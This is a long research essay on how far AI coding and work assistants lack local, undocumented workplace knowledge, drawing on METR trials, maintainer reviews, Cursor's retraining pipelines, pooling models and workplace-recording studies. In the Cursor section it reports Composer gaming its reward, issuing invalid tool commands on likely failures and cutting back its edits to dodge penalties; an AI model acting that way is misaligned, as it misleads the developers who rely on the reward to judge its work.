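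### Experienced developers with AI help

A trial by METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, instead gave AI tools to people who already had the local knowledge. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they already planned to do, each taking up to about two hours, and the researchers randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each of the 246 tasks. When it was, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

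Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the study they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR examined twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these involve local knowledge. One was that AI made no use of undocumented knowledge about the project, which METR calls "implicit repository context". The other was the developers' own familiarity with the code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, and some said their experience left little for AI to add. The remaining three explanations were the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions), and too much optimism about when AI would help.

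The evidence that undocumented knowledge contributed to the 19% slowdown comes from developers' reports, and METR did not estimate how much of the slowdown it caused. METR also warns that the trial was too small to test the explanations separately. The data are consistent with missing local knowledge causing most of the slowdown, but they don't favor that explanation over unreliable AI output, which might have wasted just as much time on a project the developer had never seen.

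METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers were increasingly using agents that carry out whole tasks. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, with more than 800 tasks between them. The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers finished 4% faster, with a margin from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

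METR thinks the true benefit was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some people declined to take part for the same reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR nevertheless says that recent models cause "material acceleration". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data using assumptions that deliberately favor large gains, and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

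The returning developers are the more informative group because they knew their projects at least as well in late 2025 as in the spring. Their local knowledge still gave them at least as much of an advantage over the AI, but AI probably went from slowing them down to speeding them up. This doesn't show that the AI had come to know the projects, because the developers could supply whatever it was missing by giving it instructions and correcting its work, which a newcomer supervising the same AI could not do.

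The new developers seem to have gained less than the returning ones, even though some of their projects were smaller and younger. This hints that unfamiliar, mature code is no longer the main obstacle, but only weakly, because the two groups' results overlap a lot and many developers and tasks are missing from the data.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Automatic tests check what a program does. Maintainers, who decide which proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), to merge into a project, also care whether a change fits the rest of the code and follows the project's habits. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the difference between these two standards.

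METR hired four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of mostly small changes. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for disagreement among maintainers.

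After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

Maintainers rejected patches for both local reasons, such as ignoring a project's standards, and general ones, such as wordy code or a fix that failed to solve the problem. Some patches broke other parts of the program, which might mean that the model didn't understand how that project fits together, or just that it was careless. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Since all of them had equal access to the projects, that difference must come from something else, so part of the 24 points is general skill.

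The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models because they got one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems with style and standards. On the other hand, the three projects are famous, so the models may well have learned their conventions in training, but a private company's conventions would be new to them.

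Merge rates on public projects provide much more data than such a study would, but they are a poor substitute for one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, so a merge often does not show that anyone checked the work. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers seem to spend more effort on AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers could be using the extra rounds to teach the agent how the project works, or simply to catch bugs.

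### Missing company knowledge as a separate cause

None of these studies compares AI systems with and without company knowledge while holding everything else fixed, and published experiments that do are hard to find. The C3 AI evaluation that Lorica describes comes from a real company, but its low pass rate does not show how many of the failures came from missing company knowledge and how many would have happened anywhere.

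Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices that it lacks information and asks a well-aimed question. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with about 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 65%. This skill matters a great deal for local knowledge, because an agent that doesn't realize it is missing the reason the billing system rounds the wrong way may "fix" the rounding instead of asking, and break a promise to the insurer's largest client. The benchmark does not measure how much worse agents do when they lack such information.

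Another pair of scores suggests that models change code more reliably than they explain it. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a corrected set of public tasks that Scale released in September 2026. In the same coding program, it scores 63.2% on Scale's test of questions about how a codebase works. The two tests have different grading rules, so the 36-point difference can't be interpreted precisely. But it fits Naur's observation that people can extend a program without understanding its design, and that the damage shows up later.

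### The size of the gap

For software tasks, the loss from working in an unfamiliar codebase or project is somewhere between 5 and 25 percentage points. The low end comes from Claude Opus 4.6 on private code, where the true loss could be zero. The high end comes from METR's maintainers, who also objected to many general faults. For tasks with complete written instructions, the loss due to local knowledge is probably in the lower half of this range. The range does not cover jobs outside software or work where nobody has written down what is needed, which is the case that matters most to the argument.

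Whether the gap between public and private tasks is shrinking depends on the measure. Between 2025 and 2026, the drop in score from public to private tasks grew from 5–8 points to 5–16 points, but shrank as a share of the public score, from 22–35% to 9–27%. The odds of success, meaning the number of tasks solved for each task failed, are a fairer measure when scores rise this much. The odds were 26% and 42% lower on private tasks than on public ones for the 2025 models, and 17% to 47% lower for the 2026 models. By that measure the gap has hardly changed, although performance on private code has improved greatly.

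Similarly, METR's maintainers accepted more AI patches from newer models, but their acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores on automatic tests. That difference is only weakly significant, and it shrinks to about 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

Newer models do much better in code they haven't seen, mainly because they have become better programmers everywhere. This helps an employer as much as a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar code would, until general skill stops being the limit. Claude Opus 5 has nearly reached that point on public tasks with complete instructions, but Morph's copy of the private results has no score for it. If Scale AI checked the private tasks for the faults that OpenAI found in the public ones and then ran Claude Opus 5 on them, a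 score well below 99% would be hard to blame on weak general programming ability.

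## What can pooled retraining learn from many workplaces, and what does it miss?

Newer models have become better programmers everywhere, and developers can get that improvement from many kinds of training data. Only the logs of deployed copies contain the reactions of people working on their own code under their own unwritten rules. Whether those reactions can prepare a model for a workplace that contributed none depends partly on how a developer uses the logs to update the weights.

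### From logs to a new release

Cursor, the code editor, has published accounts of two such pipelines. Both use reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers give each model action a numerical reward and adjust the weights to increase the average reward. For Tab, the reward depends on whether the user accepts the suggested edit.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified example in which Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and −0.15 at p = 0.1, so showing the suggestion is better in the first case and showing nothing is better in the second. The real reward also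 depends on the length of the suggestion, among other things.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain therefore came from holding back suggestions that users would have rejected.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, learns from a wider range of reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes the training cycle. Software in the editor records what users do with Composer's work, and Cursor distills billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the weights, tests the new version to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters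 because the feedback should come from the version being trained. Otherwise, users may be reacting to habits the model no longer has.

Choosing which records to keep can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

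In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. Local knowledge makes the reward hard to tune. At the insurance company, a copy should ask why the billing system rounds the wrong way, but asking about every file would waste the engineer's time. Cursor has to set one reward for everybody, and a setting that suits the average customer could discourage questions at a firm with many undocumented exceptions.

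Jackson and colleagues report results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. They do not report margins of error or how the gains varied between customers. GitHub uses a similar final check for Copilot's edit suggestions. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, tests them offline, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them, and then tries the best ones on a small share of real requests. An average over users is a sensible basis for a release, but a change that helps most users and annoys one firm with unusual habits would still pass the test.

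User feedback is also only one source of improvement. Cursor credits the gains in its later model, Composer 2.5, to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, and Cursor has emphasized the computing power the deal brings.

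### What a pool reveals about one more firm

A small statistical model can show what a developer can and cannot learn about a new firm from pooled data. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its quantities for real firms.

Suppose the right way to do some task at firm f can be described by one number, such as how many days a team should wait between finishing a change and releasing it. Write that number as m + d_f, where m is the average over all firms and d_f is firm f's difference from that average. These differences have variance T, so a large T means that firms differ a lot. In Lazear's model, where firms use the same skills in different proportions, those proportions would be part of d_f. Each local observation, such as one past release at the firm, equals the right number plus random noise with variance S.

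A developer with pooled data from a great many firms knows m almost exactly but knows nothing about d_f. Its best guess for a new firm is m, and the average squared error of that guess is T. Someone with n observations from the firm and no other data would average them, which leaves an error of S/n. Someone with both should take a weighted average, giving the local observations a weight of nT/(S + nT) and the pooled average the rest. The error is then

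TS / (S + nT)

With T = 1 and S = 4, the errors are:

| Local observations | Pooled data alone | Local data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no estimate | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.038 |

The combined error also equals S/(n + S/T), so the pool counts as S/T extra local observations, or four in the example. These help a lot on the first day, when the alternative is a guess from a single case, but very little after a hundred local observations. Adding firms to an already large pool does not raise its value from four observations to five.

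The same calculation shows the diminishing returns that Patel describes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel guesses that learning from deployment may follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each further gain takes many times more of them. If the pool contains K firms, each observed at length, the error for a new firm is T(1 + 1/K), and the part that shrinks, T/K, does follow a power law. With T = 1, the error is 1.1 for ten firms, 1.001 for a thousand and 1.000001 for a million. Going from a thousand firms to a million removes about a thousandth of the error, while four observations at the new firm itself remove half.

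Pooling is more useful than this suggests, because real work includes rare events and firms come in types. If a billing failure occurs at one firm in ten thousand, a pool of a thousand firms has about a 10% chance of containing a case, and a pool of a million should contain about a hundred. In jobs where unusual cases matter a great deal, even the millionth copy may well encounter something important. Firm types help with more common differences. If knowing that a firm is an insurer accounts for 60% of the variance between firms, the pool leaves an error of 0.4 at a new insurer instead of 1, provided that the pool includes plenty of insurers and the model can identify what type of firm it is in.

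### Getting more out of each local clue

The calculation so far assumes that S, the noise in an observation as a particular learner reads it, is fixed. That assumption accounts for much of the pessimistic result about pooling. Pooled retraining might lower S by teaching a model to read an unfamiliar firm as an experienced consultant does. After enough codebases, the model could learn that a test with a strange expected value often exists to keep an old promise, or that a file's history is a better guide to the team's habits than the official style guide.

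If training of this kind cuts the noise level S from 4 to 1, combining four local observations with the pooled average leaves an error of 0.2. With S still at 4, reaching that error would take sixteen local observations. So the pool could help a new firm a great deal even though it contains nothing about that firm.

However, better reading doesn't help when there are no local observations, because the error is then T, whatever the value of S. S also can't fall to zero, because some of the noise is in the evidence. If two old emails name different people to ask in compliance, a very good reader will notice the conflict but still not know whom to ask.

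A model that sees local context doesn't need to average firms together. Suppose half the firms in the pool write dates with the day first and half with the month first. Without information about its current firm, a model will be wrong about half the time, however much data it trains on. A model that can see one of the firm's existing files can learn to copy its format. The conflicting examples help it learn to check, since a model trained only at firms that put the day first could get the format right without looking at the files.

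Conflicting conventions do harm when nothing in the context shows which one applies. For example, the insurance team's rule against releases in the last week of a quarter isn't written in any file. A pooled model would probably release on schedule, as most firms do, because feedback from those firms would have taught it that this was right.

Snowflake, a company that hosts databases for other firms, trained a shared model to use each customer's local context. The model suggests how to complete database queries, drawing on the customer's table and column names and past queries, and serves up to 70,000 users a day. Training it on examples whose correct answers were grounded in that kind of context raised the precision of its suggestions by more than 13 percentage points on an internal test. Together with other changes, this raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 17.80% to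 26.35%, even though the new model is much smaller than the old one. Snowflake reported these figures itself, and table names are among the most neatly recorded kinds of local knowledge.

Models can also fail to use context that is available to them. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project, so code from earlier turns remained in the project for later ones. Across some 3,000 turns, the agents gradually stopped looking through the relevant code and reused less of what they had written. By the fifth turn, 50.8% of the series contained duplicated logic.

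The share of tests passed hardly changed, so a pipeline that takes its reward from tests would not penalize the neglect. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code might not detect it either, since a duplicated function can sit in a project for years before somebody fixes a bug in one copy and forgets the other.

### Codebases outside the training data

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, distinguishes keeping an update from showing that it improves later decisions, which requires benefit on "matched, held-out tasks". Cursor's A/B test doesn't show whether the new version makes better decisions in new workplaces, because the users who judged it came from the same population that supplied the feedback. A test on a codebase that contributed no data would give better evidence.

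In November 2026, researchers at Abacus.AI reported a test of roughly this kind in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026). They started from Nemotron-3.5, an open model by NVIDIA, and trained an adapter on a stronger model's 1,590 successful attempts at 489 programming tasks, many set in public repositories and the rest synthetic. They trained the model to imitate only the stronger model's actions, such as its commands and its decisions to stop. These actions made up less than 6% of the text. A separate penalty kept the model's reasoning close to what it had been.

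They then tested a compressed version of the model on LiveBench 2.0, whose coding tasks use a large production codebase that is not in the training data. The model's coding score rose from 61.3 to 72.2. Its overall score, which covers seven categories, rose from 46.5 to 50.3, but its score for research tasks fell by 3.1 points.

The model could not have learned facts about the production codebase, so it must have learned something about how to work in unfamiliar code. In the training examples, the first command explored the project 99% of the time, and 79% of submissions came after a test run. A good contractor does much the same in the first week, and learning such habits lowers S.

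The size of the gain is less certain. On five other tests of agentic coding, the same compressed model improved by only 0.7 to 3.0 points. Abacus.AI also develops and runs LiveBench, and the training data included 54 retired questions from the previous edition, along with 293 new ones that the researchers graded with that edition's software. Part of the 10.9 points may come from learning the benchmark's submission format. The result supports transfer between codebases, but it doesn't test a pipeline like Cursor's, because the training data came from a stronger model rather than from users. The researchers also didn't compare their method with training on the target codebase itself, which the developers of the SERA coding agents tried.

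When pooled lessons fail to transfer, the storage format may be at fault. Developers usually store weights in a compact format that rounds the numbers, and rounding can erase small updates. As a control, Sandha and colleagues trained a second adapter on the same data without allowing for this, using the less compressed version of the model. After rounding, it scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 63.3 for the original model in the same setup. The adapter trained to account for rounding scored 69.1.

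In one test, written lessons did not clearly transfer to new projects. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent builds a library of security principles from its own work. The paper applies the method to 184 tasks from 101 Python projects, split by project so that the 48 test tasks came from projects the agent had not learned from. It also tests a library built on SeCodePLT, a separate benchmark for secure code. Neither library made the new code significantly more secure than no guidance did. About half of the agent's attempts produced working code, and only 10.5% to 13.5% of that code was secure, compared with 81.3% to 98.5% on SeCodePLT.

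With 48 test tasks, the experiment could detect only large effects. The agent also made little use of the library. On 30 tasks where it wrote working but insecure code, it never opened the library in 10, and in the other 20 it went back to it after its first edit only 4 times. A model can use lessons trained into its weights without opening a library, so this is weak evidence against retraining. But the drop from above 80% to little more than 10% suggests that skill on self-contained exercises is a poor guide to performance on real projects, however a developer delivers the lessons.

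### Global and local aggregators

A theorem by a group of economists appears to favor many local models over one shared one. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study beliefs, not job skills. People in a network repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI aggregator trains on everyone's current beliefs and publishes a weighted average, which people then partly adopt. In each round,

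new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and a low ρ means fast updating. Beliefs eventually settle on a single value. The learning gap is the distance between this value and the best estimate anyone could make from all the information that people had at the start.

To compare global and local systems, Acemoglu and colleagues assume a majority and a minority group whose members talk mostly among themselves. There are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. A local aggregator specializes in one topic and trains only on the group that knows about it. A global aggregator covers both topics, and the weight it gives each group's beliefs in training is the same for both. They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with no aggregator, and that replacing them with a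 global one worsens learning on at least one topic.

Suppose the true answer on each topic is 1 and people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of 0. A global aggregator that puts a weight of 0.7 on the majority first outputs 0.7 on the majority's topic and 0.3 on the minority's. Raising the weight to 0.9 changes these outputs to 0.9 and 0.1. Each local aggregator first outputs 1. No single set of weights suits both topics, much as no single mixture of insurers' and hospitals' experience suits questions about both.

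Several assumptions limit what the theorem implies for pooled retraining, mainly that the global system must use the same weights for every topic. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a language model that can detect whether it is deployed at an insurer or a hospital and in effect rely on what it learned from that kind of workplace. It also counts ignorance as a belief of zero, which lowers the average, whereas a developer can leave out data from people who know nothing about a subject. Finally, it guarantees a loss on one topic but doesn't establish how large that loss is or whether the average across topics gets worse.

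The economists' other main result, about speed, has a closer parallel in coding. If a global aggregator updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve learning across all the networks and degrees of reliance on AI that they consider, but above some threshold speed, practically none do. Fast updating is harmful because the aggregator keeps training on beliefs it has just shaped.

A coding model could fall into a similar loop. If engineers at a thousand firms accept its usual style because it is good enough, that style will appear in the next round of logs as evidence of what engineers want. Each firm's own habits would then slowly disappear from the data, and perhaps from the firm. The pooled model would fit better, but only because firms had become more alike by adapting to it. Cursor's five-hour cycle looks like very fast updating, but its situation differs from the economists'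 model, in which people get no new information after the start. Every rejected edit gives Cursor information that did not come from its own model.

Acemoglu and colleagues leave systems that combine global and local parts to future research. Most companies that use AI already have a system like this, in which a shared model reads local documents. In the statistical illustration, combining global and local parts always works better than using either alone.

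### A collective of copies

In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo argues that Patel should compare the human employee with all the copies together rather than with one copy. He imagines the copies as a company within the AI company. They study records of their work and talk to customers to find out which missing skill is holding customers back. They then put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work building training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and update every copy.

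He grants that the collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person to become good at something, but tens of thousands of copies can gather data at once. Suppose a person learns a job in one year and the collective needs a thousand years of experience. Twenty thousand copies would gather that in about 18 days. Even if building the environments and training the model took several more months, the collective would still have learned the job faster than the person, and every copy would then know it.

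Patel agrees with much of this. His essay cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model. He thinks people underestimate how powerful this will be once AI systems can learn the way people do, though he expects human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years. The disagreement is largely over whether today's expensive method of teaching skills one environment at a time could achieve most of the same results before then.

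Kokotajlo concedes that the collective could not learn to win a war this way, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

The exception applies to much more than war. Pooling works because many copies can meet the same kind of task in many places, but there is only one of each company. Twenty thousand copies at other firms observe nothing that is peculiar to the insurer. Putting more copies inside the insurer helps with things that happen often. If the company gets a thousand bug reports a week, fifty copies that share notes could learn the usual causes much sooner than one engineer could. But extra copies don't give the company more quarter-ends to learn from, since there are only four a year.

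The collective learns about such rare events no faster than a new employee does, although it may be better prepared because it has seen how other firms behave at the end of a quarter. The insurer might replace its billing system only once in twenty years, so neither the copies nor most of the staff will have seen it done there before.

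## Can know-how that nobody has written down be turned into data?

An insurer replaces its billing system once in twenty years, but most of what its staff know comes from work they do every week. If that work left usable records, a model could learn from them. Whether a model can learn this know-how depends on why nobody has written it down.

Some know-how is undocumented only because nobody has asked about it. A colleague who knows why the billing system rounds some premiums the wrong way could explain it in two minutes, but someone needs the time to ask her and write up the answer. Other know-how is hard to record because its owner can't put it into words. A senior engineer may look at two odd pieces of code, fix one and leave the other alone, and be right both times without being able to say how she knew. Asking her more questions does little, so the data have to come from watching her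 work.

### Paint trials that never became data

A production engineer who worked on vehicle launches at Toyota describes paint matching, which can look like a craft that depends on skilled hands, as repeated testing and adjustment. Each new model typically brought five or six new color variants. Engineers in Japan defined the colors, but plants in other countries often bought their materials locally. Resin parts such as bumpers sometimes came out a slightly different shade from the metal body, even with the same paint, and a difference that was hard to see could still fail the launch standard. So the engineers painted test parts, adjusted pigment ratios and process settings, talked to suppliers about materials, and painted again until the colors matched, then repeated the process at the next launch.

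Every trial was an experiment with known inputs and a visible result, and the engineers could have put both into words. The results ended up in reports, emails to suppliers, spreadsheets and people's memories, where they were of little use to anyone who had not been there. The engineer blames the way Toyota paid for launches. Each launch had its own budget, which did not cover keeping records for the next team, and the extra work of repeating old trials looked like normal schedule pressure.

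Suppose each of six colors takes four trials. One launch then yields 24 results, and twenty launches yield 480. If one table recorded the pigment ratios, resin composition, settings and final shade of each trial, a model could use it to suggest a good first trial at a plant it had no data from. Local resin would differ, so the engineers would still run trials, but probably fewer. This account is one person's recollection, and nobody measured how many trials better records would have saved.

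### What interviews get out of experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to capture know-how by interviewing experts and turning their answers into if-then rules. Programs called expert systems then reasoned from these rules. Some of these systems worked, including XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used for years to check and complete customers' computer orders. But getting rules out of people was so slow that the field called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The rules also went out of date, and the company had to keep rewriting XCON's as its products changed.

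Researchers have since found better ways to draw out what experts know. In a think-aloud session, the expert talks while solving a real problem. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes her through the decisions a task involves. *Expert Mind* (2026), which proposes a system for preserving expertise in the energy sector, reports that think-aloud sessions capture experts' reasoning and that interviewers have used cognitive task analysis in aviation, military operations and nuclear energy. Both methods still depend on what the expert can put into words, and someone then has to organize her answers into something a newcomer can use.

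Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared what experts say with what a model can infer from what they do. The task was to reply to a child who has just made a mistake in math. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. It had also asked experts how they would have replied to hundreds of mistakes in real conversations. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and had it write its own guide to how the experts think. GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations.

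The researchers then gave 456 people with no math tutoring experience one of the guides or no guide, and had them reply to five mistakes each. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview guide cut the gap to 0.43, and the guide based on the conversations closed it.

Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, but the details support it less well. The guide based on conversations scored 0.82 points higher than the interview guide on caring, but not significantly higher on usefulness. Its extra advice was to acknowledge the child's effort and to end with encouragement, which any of the four tutors could have said. The interviews had already elicited this know-how. The guide based on them mentioned encouraging and motivating the student, but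 buried both in long lists of options.

Another doubt is that the scoring may reward a warm tone more than good teaching. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of replies and agreed fairly well with one another, but in a companion test, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than replies GPT-4o wrote with no guide.

The guide that GPT-4o wrote without any conversations worked about as well as the interview guide, leaving a gap of 0.48. Four experts had told their interviewers roughly what the model could produce from its general training. That is plausible for teaching arithmetic, which is much the same everywhere, but general training does not give a model comparable knowledge of the insurer's compliance department.

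### What a record of work contains

Suppose the insurer records everything its engineer does on her computer. The record would contain her keystrokes, edits and messages, the tickets (logged requests or faults) she closes and, eventually, whether each change caused a failure. It would not contain her reasons, the options she rejected, or what the head of claims told her in the corridor. In *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, Avini and Trez (2026) say that much of a firm's unwritten knowledge is in chat threads, voice notes, recorded calls and the gap between what the sales database shows and what happened. Software can read all of these except the gap. Avini and Trez propose a system for capturing such knowledge, partly on behalf of a company in that business, and leave the full empirical test to future work.

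Even a bare log can reveal a rule that nobody wrote down, such as the insurer's team's rule against releases in the last week of a quarter. If the team made two releases a week on average, at random times, the chance that a given week had none would be e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%. The chance that four quarter-end weeks were all empty would be e<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.03%. A program that checked a thousand such patterns would still have about a 28% chance of finding at least one that arose by luck. After eight quarter-ends, the chance for each pattern falls to about one in nine million, so two years of logs would be enough to find the team's rule.

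The logs would not show whether the rule exists because of an audit, a client's request or a single incident years ago. A copy that has learned only the pattern may hold back an urgent security fix during that week, or keep waiting long after the reason has lapsed. The reason is most useful when circumstances change, but recorded behavior shows only what people did in circumstances that had already come up.

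When an AI system drafts work and a person corrects it, the record preserves an option the person rejected, which an ordinary file of finished work omits. Scale AI sells a product that stores each step an AI agent took, along with any human edits, and uses them to improve the agent's saved notes, its instructions and tools, or the model itself. The company says that approvals, ratings and written corrections are rare, and that most feedback lies in how people change the work. It reports no results. Such records can also mislead, because an expert in a hurry will accept a draft that is merely adequate, and it will be recorded as good.

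### An assistant trained on the best workers' chats

The strongest evidence that recorded work can pass on unwritten skill comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large company that sells business software to small firms. Its support workers, mostly in the Philippines, answer technical questions in chats that last about 40 minutes.

The assistant was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its developer fine-tuned it on past chats labeled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to top performers' chats. While a worker chatted with a customer, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documents. The worker could ignore the assistant.

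The company rolled the assistant out gradually, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited. Members of the same team therefore got access months apart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among workers who did not yet have it, adjusting for time in the job. The data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom got access.

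With the assistant, workers solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% increase over the average of 1.97. Managers decided who got access when, which could bias the comparison. But a pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the assistant, gave similar results. The researchers did not know which workers were in the pilot's control group, so they compared the half with the assistant to all other workers without access.

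Nearly all of the gain went to weaker and newer workers. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not get significantly faster, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. People with more than a year in the job solved no more problems per hour than before. The study also tracked newcomers month by month, which the research on surgeons and on German firms did not. Without the assistant, newcomers went from about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 after eight to ten months, and with it they reached 2.5 in two months.

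Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the habits of the best workers, such as asking more questions before offering a solution. The distribution of gains fits this, since top performers had little to learn from their own chats, and so does the change in workers' messages. The similarity between the messages of low- and high-skill workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical meaning, and the low-skill workers changed their writing more. But messages also depend on what customers ask, and the researchers call this comparison only suggestive.

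When software failures took the assistant offline, people who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned something they could use without it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Such failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the people who followed the suggestions closely may have differed in other ways.

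Some of the 15% probably did not come from top performers' habits. The assistant made workers' English more fluent, and its links may have saved them time searching for documents. The study also does not separate local knowledge, such as which setting in the company's payroll program causes an error, from general skill, such as asking good diagnostic questions.

Recorded work may also become less useful for training as people rely on the assistant. The top performers increasingly followed its suggestions, even though their results got slightly worse. The developer used their chats for further training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant during the study but warn that later versions may have fewer original solutions to learn from.

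### Why support chats are easy to learn from

The 3 million chats average about 580 per worker. If a problem comes up once in 10,000 chats, the average worker in the data had about a 6% chance of having seen it, while the company had about 300 examples. Accordingly, the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare topics, shortening chats by about 14%, compared with 10% on the most common topics and 11% on the rarest. It made no suggestion when it had too few examples.

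Almost everything that matters in a support chat is in the text, and the company knows soon afterward whether the customer's problem is solved. The workers did much the same job and worked alone, and the product was fairly stable. The assistant could therefore learn one company's local knowledge from the pooled experience of that company's staff, with no help from other firms.

The insurer's software team has perhaps six engineers with different duties, so it produces few examples of any one judgment. The engineers settle a good deal in conversation. It may take years to find out whether a design decision was sound, so much of the outcome data does not exist yet. Most skilled jobs lie somewhere between the software team and the support desk, and a large claims department would be closer to the support desk.

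### Recording, buying and asking

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, with occasional screenshots, to train agents that can do office work on their own, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The tool captured what was on the screen but did not read files or attachments, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*.

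Meta mostly wanted to teach its models general skills. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the internal announcement, in which Meta said that models do well at coding and research but lack basic computer habits, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Dropdown menus work the same way in every office, so recordings from a single employer could teach a skill that every copy of a model needs. The recordings would reveal much less about why Meta's staff make the choices they do.

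The program produced no published results. Meta suspended it in June after an engineer found that people across the company could see the recordings, which included private conversations. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a manager said in July that the data had not gone into Meta's latest models, while the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the data had been more useful than expected. Meta has not explained how it used the data.

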